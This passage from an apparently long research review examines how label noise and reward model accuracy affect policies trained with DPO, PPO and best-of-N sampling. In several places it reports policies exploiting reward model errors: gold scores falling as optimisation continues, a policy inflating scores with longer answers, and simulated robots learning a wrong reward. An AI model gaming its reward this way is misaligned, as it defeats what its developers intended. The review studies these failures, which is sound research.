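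One possible reason is that a strong model can already do many language tasks, so even poor labels are enough to identify the task. Preference labels also have to convey what a particular group of people wants, which the model may have no other way to learn. If so, label quality matters more for reward models than for ordinary classifiers. The weak model's errors were also harder to overcome than random flips, because they fell on particular kinds of example.

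*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller penalty for weak labels. It used six preference datasets, with teachers of 1 to 2 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, students trained on their teachers' labels were on average 1.0 point less accurate than the same models trained on the original labels. The paper's figures imply that the teachers were only about 2.2 points less accurate than the models trained on the original labels, so the students recovered a little more than half the gap. The difference in expertise was much smaller than that between GPT-4 and GPT-2. The students also learned from the teachers' probabilities, which contain more information than a bare choice.

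Le and colleagues also tested the students on other datasets of the same broad type, where the students fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 of those points. The rest remained when the models trained on the original labels, so better labels for the training pairs would have closed less than a fifth of the total gap.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Even if expert labels are better, a developer can afford fewer of them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested how to divide a fixed budget between good labels, priced at $1 each, and weak labels, priced at $0.10 each. The weak labels came from a fine-tuned half-billion-parameter model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first on the weak labels and then on good labels for different examples.

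The tasks were classification questions with known answers, such as whether a statement correctly answers a science question, and none involved preferences. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three datasets. The share of money follows from the two prices.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
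| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | About half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only weak labels, because a few dozen good ones weren't enough to train on. With a large budget, it was best to buy almost only good labels. With a budget in between, a mixture worked better than either kind alone. The model first learned most of what it could from the weak labels, and a smaller number of good labels then corrected it.

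If a weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one, weak labels provide more information for the same money at any budget, as long as fewer than about 34% of them are wrong. But that formula assumes the errors are random. In the experiment, good labels gave better results once the budget was large enough, probably because the weak model's mistakes were consistent and more weak labels repeated them. A developer should therefore find out whether cheap annotators make random mistakes or the same ones before deciding how many labels to buy.

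Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the examples where the partly trained model was least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 but made no difference at the other budgets. It also requires annotators to wait for the first stage of training to finish.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 good labels drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. Burns and colleagues got poor results on preference data, so a reward model may need more good labels than these experiments suggest.

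The Skywork team gives budgeting advice for actual preference data, using the example of a developer with $50,000. The developer spends half on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the other half on 500,000 guided machine labels at $0.05 each and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. This plan exceeds the budget, because the machine labels alone cost $25,000. Buying half as many would leave enough money to filter 1.25 million pairs. The prices are assumed, and the best split for preference data remains an open question.

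The project's own human labelling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. At the estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the total would be $8,000 to $80,000, although some annotators were authors who worked unpaid.

### Better labels or better responses

A carefully made dataset often has better responses as well as better labels, and a policy can benefit from the responses even if the labels are no more accurate. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them by reward model score and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different pairings. The responses varied between pairings, but the chosen one always had the higher score, so no label was wrong when judged by reward model score.

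On UltraFeedback prompts, the researchers first kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen response from second worst to best. This raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they instead kept the best response as the chosen one and changed the rejected response from second best to worst, the win rate rose only from 33.6% to 36.5%. The first gain, of more than ten points, is larger than many of the effects reported for label cleaning, even though label accuracy did not change.

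A wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses makes a pair easier to label, but it improved the policy only slightly. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

The mathematics of DPO helps explain why. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the ideal policy is

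π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting policy, π_l cancels π_ref and the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues tested a related case, in which the rejected responses came from the policy as it trained. The starting model had a win rate of 12.7%. DPO raised it to 37.6%, and imitating the chosen responses, which uses no comparisons, raised it to 35.8%, or 93% of DPO's improvement.

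Comparisons between whole datasets mix these effects. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, an outside reward model agreed with 70% to 80% of the labels in each of four public datasets, yet the benefits of training on them differed widely. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained an average of 3.9 points across 14 benchmarks from TuluDPO, a broad mixture of tasks, but only 0.4 from HelpSteer, a smaller dataset with more poorly written prompts. The reward model agreed with a higher share of the labels in a fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs. That dataset covers only programming, so it raised the average by less than 0.1 points, although it gave the best results on the two coding benchmarks.

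To isolate the effect of the labels, an experimenter has to keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only which response is marked as better, for example by relabelling UltraFeedback pairs with its separate ratings for each quality instead of its overall scores. Even then, label quality and response quality are linked in DPO, because a wrong label makes the worse response the chosen one. In one of Pan and colleagues' datasets, the chosen response scored 3.54 higher than the rejected one on average. Flipping 25% of those labels at random would lower the average score of the chosen responses by about 0.9. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with similar score gaps, a drop of 2.2 in the chosen responses' score lowered the win rate by 8.7 points, so a drop of 0.9 might lower it by about 3.5. The flipped pairs would do further harm by training the policy away from the better responses.

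## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

With best-of-N and PPO, preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model, so the value of better labels depends on how much the policy improves when the reward model is a few points more accurate. Wen and colleagues tested this most directly, because their ten reward models differed only in the number of flipped training labels.

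### Ninety pairings of ten reward models

All ten reward models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and were trained on the same roughly 105,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Every pair flipped in the 10% set was also flipped in the 25% set, so the training labels for those two models differed on exactly 15% of pairs. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairings. In each pairing, the proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs that it ranks in the same order as the gold model.

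The team used each reward model to pick the best of 1,280 responses, and also trained a policy against it with PPO and no KL penalty. For each pairing of a proxy with a gold model, they calculated what share of the gain from using the gold model the proxy achieved. They call this share the normalised drop ratio and, despite the name, a higher ratio is better.

Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO, so it accounted for about 57% of the variation under best-of-N and 41% under PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce policies with quite different ratios.

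Choosing the most accurate proxy was still much better than choosing at random. Suppose a policy scores 1 for ranking first among the nine, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The policy from the most accurate proxy averaged 0.63 under best-of-N and 0.52 under PPO, while a random choice would average 0.31.

The 90 pairings reuse the same ten policies, so these correlations are less precise than they would be with 90 independent pairings. A second set of PPO results, with the same reward models and again no KL penalty, gives a rank correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61. In half of the pairings, the gold model was trained on more flipped labels than the proxy it was used to evaluate. The test therefore shows how well a proxy's agreement with a gold model predicts the gold model's score for the policy trained on that proxy, whether or not that score is a good measure of quality.

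### Diminishing returns to accuracy

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score is the true score plus unrelated noise, with both following normal distributions. They solved their equations numerically, but the same assumption gives a simple formula for best-of-N. If the reward model ranks a share a of pairs correctly, then

share of the possible gain = sin(180° × (a − ½))

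The square of this figure is the share of the rise in the reward model's own score that is real.

| Reward model accuracy | Share of the possible best-of-N gain | Share of the score increase that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Raising the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 73% adds 7 percentage points to the share of the possible gain that the policy achieves, but raising it from 90% to 93% adds only 2 or 3. Accuracy here means agreement with correct labels on responses like those the policy writes.

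The formula fails when the reward model's errors depend on the content of a response. In one of the team's best-of-N tests, the gold model had no flipped labels, and the gold score hardly fell as N grew. In another, 15% of the gold model's labels were flipped, and the gold score eventually declined under nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first test.

### Where PPO stops responding

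In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder benchmark on which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. They tested how well its scores predict policy quality, using 113 reward models for best-of-N and 17 for PPO. As scores rose, policy quality levelled off sooner with PPO than with best-of-N.

With best-of-16, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the responses it chose was 0.87. The team deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the responses. Stronger models got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less, so the 0.87 comes from a setup that favours a high correlation.

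PPO started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and coding. In the table, "lineage" is the model the developers built the reward model from.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 76.2 to 85.9 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
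| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 67.9, 54.2, 21.9 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Policy's lineage, different prompts | 2 | 66.7, 65.6 | 88.3, 87.1 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 88.6 to 89.3 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher score on RewardBench 2 did not lead to a better policy. The lowest-scoring model produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring model produced one that scored 59.8. Two of the nine had identical listed settings, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so chance could explain most of the spread in policy scores.

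The reward models trained with flipped labels extend the comparison to lower accuracy. One of them used the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of training passes as a reward model in the first row. Flipping labels lowered the score on the original RewardBench from 76.2 to 67.9, leaving 68% of the reward model's lead over chance. The policy's gain over its starting point fell from 6.6 points to 2.3, leaving only 35%. A reward model close to chance left the policy where it started, and one that was usually wrong made it much worse.

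The paper doesn't give the share of labels flipped. It may be a little over 30%, since DeBERTa kept 74% of its lead over chance in Wu's experiment with 30% of labels flipped. The comparison involves only one policy of each kind, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that PPO can magnify the harm from flipped labels.

Cleaner labels would therefore have mattered a great deal for the weakest reward models here but hardly at all, on these benchmarks, for the strongest. The plateau may look flatter than it is because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline. A better reward model might have delayed that decline, which would help a developer who cannot tell when to stop training.

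### Larger gains in best-of-N than in PPO

Ivison and colleagues had already found that large improvements in reward models barely changed the policies trained on them with PPO. They trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 56.8 across their benchmarks and scored 46.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

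| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Policy average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The broader mix raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by 18.8 points and its best-of-16 gain by 1.5, but the PPO policy's average fell by 0.6. That fall is probably due to chance, since another run in the paper with the same setup as the first row averages 61.7 instead of 62.2.

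About 40% of the increase on RewardBench also came from safety pairs, where the reward model's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 85.9%. The policy had little to gain there, because it already scored 91.8 on safety before PPO. A reward model that scored only 61.0 on RewardBench still trained a good policy here, although a score of 67.9 went with a poor policy in the experiment by Malik and colleagues. The 61.0 was low partly because of safety and deliberately tricky pairs. The reward model may have been more accurate on the ordinary UltraFeedback prompts used for PPO, which may explain the different result.

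An average across benchmarks can hide improvements that users would notice. The policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on the mix, had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2. It scored 5.5 points above the policy trained with the smallest reward model, even though its benchmark average was 0.4 points lower. But GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's preference labels and also judged AlpacaEval 2, so some of that gain may reflect GPT-4's biases.

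Mathematics was the clearest exception to the small effects. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters with UltraFeedback labels raised the policy's GSM8K score from 53.0% to 58.0%. The larger reward model trained on the mix picked correct answers just as well, reaching 67.5% with best-of-16, but its PPO policy scored only 51.5%, so its ability to pick correct answers evidently did not carry over to the policy.

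The training prompts may have been part of the problem. When the team ran PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set instead of UltraFeedback, both large reward models produced substantial gains, and the best policy reached 62%. The smallest reward model did worse with prompts from outside UltraFeedback, probably because its training data contained nothing like them.

When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model but held up with the larger one, so they used a weaker penalty with the 70-billion-parameter models. Better labels might also make a weaker penalty workable, but an experiment that keeps the penalty fixed would not show this.

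### Accuracy on the right prompts, for the right people

A single accuracy figure averages over many kinds of prompt, and only some of them may matter for the policy. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy in each RewardBench category with policy quality in each category. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy in the other categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. The researchers suggest that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO training.

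The quality of the responses in the test pairs also mattered. The most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO. This makes sense because PPO optimizes the policy further, so the reward model more often compares good responses. Annotators also tend to make more mistakes on these pairs. A developer planning to use PPO may therefore benefit more from labelling strong responses carefully than from spreading the same effort over the whole dataset.

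Calibration error, by contrast, was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. Flipping labels lowered calibration error in one of Shen and colleagues' tests, and these weak correlations are another reason not to count that as an improvement.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* matched the accuracy test to its purpose more closely than most studies, and it found a strong relationship between accuracy and policy quality. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine popular reward models each rank 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a lower-ranked response as the rejected one, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's set of pairs with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes from users who didn't know which policy they were judging.

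A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes predicted its policy's rating better than any other measure the researchers tried. The correlation was about 0.77, and it rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' ratings.

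With nine reward models and a measured correlation of 0.77, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures after seeing the results, which makes it more likely that the best one fit well partly by chance. The setup also favoured a high correlation, because the votes used to measure accuracy, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Chatbot Arena.

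Users' ratings of the policies differed modestly, from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the Llama model they were trained from. On the usual Elo scale, the highest-rated policy would win 56% of votes against the lowest-rated. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below the original Llama model, although those differences are within the margin of error.

The match between the reward model and the policy can matter too. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the best results with best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained on them with PPO gained at most 2.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy share a base model and differ only in their later training. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. Reward models also ranked responses from their own lineage slightly higher than other reward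 models did, though it is unclear whether this caused the small PPO gains.

A reward model doesn't always need to share a lineage with the policy it trains. The Skywork reward models improved both a Llama policy and a Qwen policy, and no reward model could share a lineage with both. The Tulu result may depend on the training recipe, so it needs repeating with other model families. Until then, a developer comparing cleaner and noisier labels should build both reward models from the same starting model, preferably one related to the policy.

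### When the less accurate reward model wins

Some researchers go further and report that too much accuracy does harm. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train three sizes of T5, which is older and much smaller than today's language models, to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and report that for all three qualities the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

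The reward models were checkpoints taken after 2 to 5,730 steps of training on the same labels, so the less accurate ones had trained for less time. Even if the paradox is real, it is about how long to train a reward model, not whether to clean its data.

The evidence for it is also weak. Three other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracy was only 70% to 78%, about the same as that of the most accurate reward models in the experiment, so a better policy could easily have scored lower. The paper presents the best results from a grid of reward models and PPO training steps, apparently using a single random seed. Only one reward model on each task can be the most accurate, so if chance decided which policy scored highest, that policy would usually have been trained with one of the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one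 type of reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) is a larger test and gives better evidence that accuracy can mislead. It studied language models that judge which of two stories is better. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A gold model with 32 billion parameters labelled all their training data, so the labels contained no noise by that model's standards.

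The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges then provided the preference labels for training policies with online DPO, by comparing new pairs of responses from the current policy. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold model. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the peak rating was 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge.

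Training too long against an accurate judge could erase its advantage. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy that used the trained judge reached a higher peak than the one that used the untrained judge, but by step 460 its score had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the fully trained one.

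The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge, so it may have shared some biases with the winning judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, and no people rated the stories. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. Among the verdict-only judges, which were all trained the same way, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

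Theory offers one reason why a less accurate reward model can sometimes train a better policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplest case, the pressure to produce a response grows at the rate

probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a policy writes an excellent response worth 1.0 only 1% of the time, a mediocre one worth 0.5 40% of the time, and responses worth 0 the rest of the time. The average score is 0.21. If a response's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the gap between its score and the average, the rate is 0.116 for the mediocre response and 0.008 for the excellent one. Training with perfect scores therefore increases the mediocre response's probability faster at first. If a faulty reward model scores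 the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent response becomes more likely, so the error helps the policy even though it makes the reward model less accurate.

Other errors make no difference because the policy rarely writes the responses they affect. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlations were still weak in some settings. Their proofs cover a simplified policy answering a single prompt. Developers also can't count on mislabelled data to produce helpful errors.

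Two other recent results suggest that overall accuracy misses important faults. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones gave better policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, but that a higher RewardBench score didn't always give a better policy. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its scores partly by writing longer answers. The choice of reward model changed coding results by less than 1%. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of generative reward models on one benchmark correlated only 0.37 with policy quality, while a score that also included the quality of the models' reasoning correlated 0.95. However, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken the correlation even if accuracy mattered.

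### What set the reward models apart

Most of these studies changed something other than label noise, which goes a long way towards explaining why they disagree.

| Study | What differed between reward models | Policy training | Effect of higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Share of flipped labels | Best-of-N, PPO | Better policies, with wide variation |
| Malik and colleagues, flipped labels | Flipped labels | PPO | Much better policies |
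| Malik and colleagues, first nine | Data and training settings | PPO | None |
| Ivison and colleagues | Data mix and size | PPO | Small, except in mathematics |
| Frick and colleagues | Developer, data and size | DPO | Higher ratings from users |
| Chen and colleagues | Length of training | PPO | Best policies at moderate accuracy |
| Raychev and colleagues | Training method | Online DPO | Usually worse policies |

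In the two experiments where only the labels differed, more accurate reward models gave better policies. This is expected because random flips add no new bias, whereas a change of dataset or training method can raise test accuracy while giving the reward model new faults for the policy to exploit. The size of the accuracy difference also matters. Flipping labels can produce reward models anywhere between chance and full accuracy, while popular public reward models are often only a few points apart.

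Wen and colleagues also used best-of-N to compare reward models that differed in two other ways. Accuracy was clearly more strongly linked to policy quality among reward models built from different Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, than among those trained on different amounts of the same data. The researchers think the second link was weak because those reward models had such similar accuracy.

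How hard the policy optimizes the reward also affects the link between accuracy and policy quality. Raising the KL penalty in PPO from 0 to 0.05 increased their rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, and raising it further to 0.10 lowered the correlation slightly to 0.63. But as the penalty rose, the most accurate reward model became less likely to give the best policy. Wen and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty limits how much the policy can gain from a good reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that the link also depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary, which accuracy does not measure.

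Real improvements in labels are seldom as large or as random as the flips in these experiments. Ivison and colleagues came close to testing a realistic improvement when they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and pool of responses but changed how they derived the preferences. Averaging the separate ratings for each quality, instead of using the overall score, raised the DPO policy's average evaluation score from 60.3 to 61.0. Truthfulness and instruction-following each rose by 1.7 points and reasoning by 2.1, while coding fell by 0.6. The new rule may also have changed which responses were paired, so some of the gain could come from better examples.

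The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much cleaner labels could improve best-of-N. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF test labels are wrong and the errors are independent, DeBERTa's accuracy of about 67% would be about 84% against correct labels. Cutting label noise from 25% to 10% might add 4.6 points to the 84%, and the reward model would then achieve 94% of the possible best-of-N gain instead of 88%. The benefit could be larger if the policy's own responses are harder to tell apart than the test pairs, because the reward model would then start from a lower accuracy.

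## Reward model errors that clean labels leave in place

A reward model trained on perfect labels would still make mistakes. It may have too few preference pairs to learn from, be too small or lack the information needed to judge a response, or have to score responses during policy training that differ from those in its training data.

Better labels remove the errors caused by wrong labels and partly make up for a shortage of pairs, since cutting random noise from 25% to 10% has roughly the effect of collecting 2.6 times as many labels. They do much less to fix errors caused by the model's own limits. A reward model that can't open a web page may be unable to tell a working link from an invented one, however accurate its labels. Better labels also do little about distribution shift. If annotators never saw a certain kind of response, the reward model has to extrapolate from other responses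 to score it, and correct labels on those don't guarantee an accurate score.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that reward model errors can harm policies even without label noise. In every training pair, they labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. (They also tried drawing labels at random, but the results were noisier.) When they optimized policies against proxy reward models trained on the noise-free labels, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gold scores improved with more pairs or larger proxies, so having too few pairs and small proxies explains part of the problem.

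Normally distributed noise unrelated to the gold score doesn't explain the fall. If that were the only error in a proxy's scores, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but would never go down. Either the noise wasn't normally distributed, or the proxies overrated particular kinds of response and training made those responses more common.

### Simulated robots with accurate rewards

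In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in simulated robots, where the true reward is a known formula. They mixed random actions into a well-trained policy to produce runs of varying quality, and used the true reward to label pairs of runs. They then trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these pairs and trained a new policy on the network's scores.

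| Task | Reward model accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

All the labels were correct. In the feeding task, most training runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Moving in that direction also brings the spoon closer to the mouth until it reaches the face, but the policy kept moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

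The same experiments help separate the causes of error. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, so a shortage of pairs had caused much of the error on that task. The same increase raised success at scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. Missing information did as much harm as having too few pairs. In another version of the feeding task, the reward model couldn't observe the food. The policy trained with it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information.

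The team then replaced the clean labels with labels sampled with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Only about 3% of the labels were wrong in the datasets for which the paper gives a count. Accuracy on test pairs was at least as high as before, but the policies did far worse.

To find out why, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one in the feeding task. Their measure ignores differences that wouldn't change the best behaviour, and a distance of 0 means two rewards are equivalent.

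| Labels | Distance on the training runs | Distance on states reached during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training runs but further from it in the states the policy visited. It may have been closer on the training runs because Bradley-Terry labels contain information about the size of the difference in reward, which clean labels don't.

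The differences behind the reversal are small. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same clean-label reward was 0.309 from the truth on another set of policy states, so the result may depend on which states the team sampled. The reversal has some support, since noise also led policies further from the training runs in three of four comparisons. Cleaner labels may therefore reduce some of the damage from distribution shift, even though they add no information about the states that the training runs missed.

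In another of the team's tests, a simulated annotator skipped every pair in which both runs were bad. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs was again at least as high as with the full set of clean labels, but the policy was again far worse. Some of the cleaning methods described earlier remove pairs with two bad responses, which could likewise leave a reward model unable to tell a bad response from a terrible one.

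These robots are an extreme case because their reward models were tiny networks trained from scratch on a few dozen measurements. A reward model for text instead starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about the kind of text it scores.

### Correct rankings with scores too close together

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* traces this to low reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared reward margin between two such responses:

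reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

where y and y′ are two responses that the policy writes independently. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good response or a bad one. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the variance is 0.25. If it scores them 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is only 0.01, although the ranking is the same. By the growth rule that Shang and colleagues used, the good response's probability initially grows at a rate of 0.25 with the wide scores and 0.05 with the narrow ones.

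The paper proves a minimum for the time that policy gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum grows in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so dividing the variance by eight doubles it. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores, and it holds however accurate the reward model is. For a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, the paper also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can still train the policy quickly if it scores one excellent response far above everything else.

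The researchers tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They labelled all the preference pairs with the true reward and varied how many came from the policy instead of UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, with the same rankings but smaller gaps. The table gives some of the results, with all the rewards on the same scale.

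| Reward used to train the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Reward model, half from each source | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Reward model, all pairs from UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

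For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the reward model and could start to fall as the policy exploited the model's mistakes. Training on the compressed reward was significantly slower than training on less accurate reward models.

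After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only six rewards: the five trained reward models and the compressed true reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow.

The accuracy columns are further evidence that clean labels don't prevent distribution shift. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy. Labelling the policy's own responses raised the 59% to 66%. Checking the UltraFeedback labels could not have produced this gain, because they were already correct.

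### Whether noise slows training

Random label flips shrink reward margins, so they should also lower reward variance. If flipping 25% of the labels halved every margin, the variance would fall to a quarter of its original value, and the minimum training time in the theorem would be about 1.6 times as long.

Multiplying every score by two undoes a uniform shrinkage like this, restoring the margins and the variance, and developers commonly rescale rewards to a standard spread anyway. But flipped labels shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, and rescaling can't correct that.

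Suppose response A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 99.9% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. With clean labels, A scores 1.39 above B and B scores 6.91 above C, so the gap between A and B is 17% of the whole range. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the gaps shrink to 0.62 and 1.10, and the gap between A and B becomes 36% of the range. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change that percentage. If the developer scales them until A is again 1.39 above B, B is only about 2.5 above C. Training on these scores then puts relatively too much weight on choosing between two good answers and too little on avoiding the terrible one.

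Rescaling can also magnify the reward model's errors. If a policy's responses to a prompt are all equally good, their scores should be nearly equal. Some training methods divide by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, which can make tiny errors in those scores affect the rewards as much as real differences in quality would.

Some indirect evidence suggests that low score variance isn't the main problem with poor reward models. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie et al., 2025) trained policies against three reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% on held-out pairs and score variances of 0.194, 0.116 and 0.067 on a validation set. On 200 prompts judged by GPT-4o, the policy from the most accurate reward model had a net advantage (wins minus losses) of 4 points over the policy from the middle one, which could easily be chance, and 25 points over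 the policy from the least accurate one.

The team then added a small bonus to low-scoring responses when the policy's written reasoning contained phrases typical of careful thought. This cut the 25-point gap to 8 points, although the variance of the weakest reward model's scores fell slightly, from 0.067 to 0.065. The three models had labels of the same quality but received different amounts of training. A direct way to test label noise would be to train one policy on a noisy reward model's scores and another on the same scores rescaled to match the spread of the clean model's scores.

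### Fresh errors in automatic checkers

A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. If it overrates answers with invented links, it does so throughout the policy's training, and the policy earns more reward by writing more such answers. An annotator's random misclicks, by contrast, favour no particular kind of response and tend to average out.

Researchers have compared the two mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This setup has no reward model, so they can control the errors directly.

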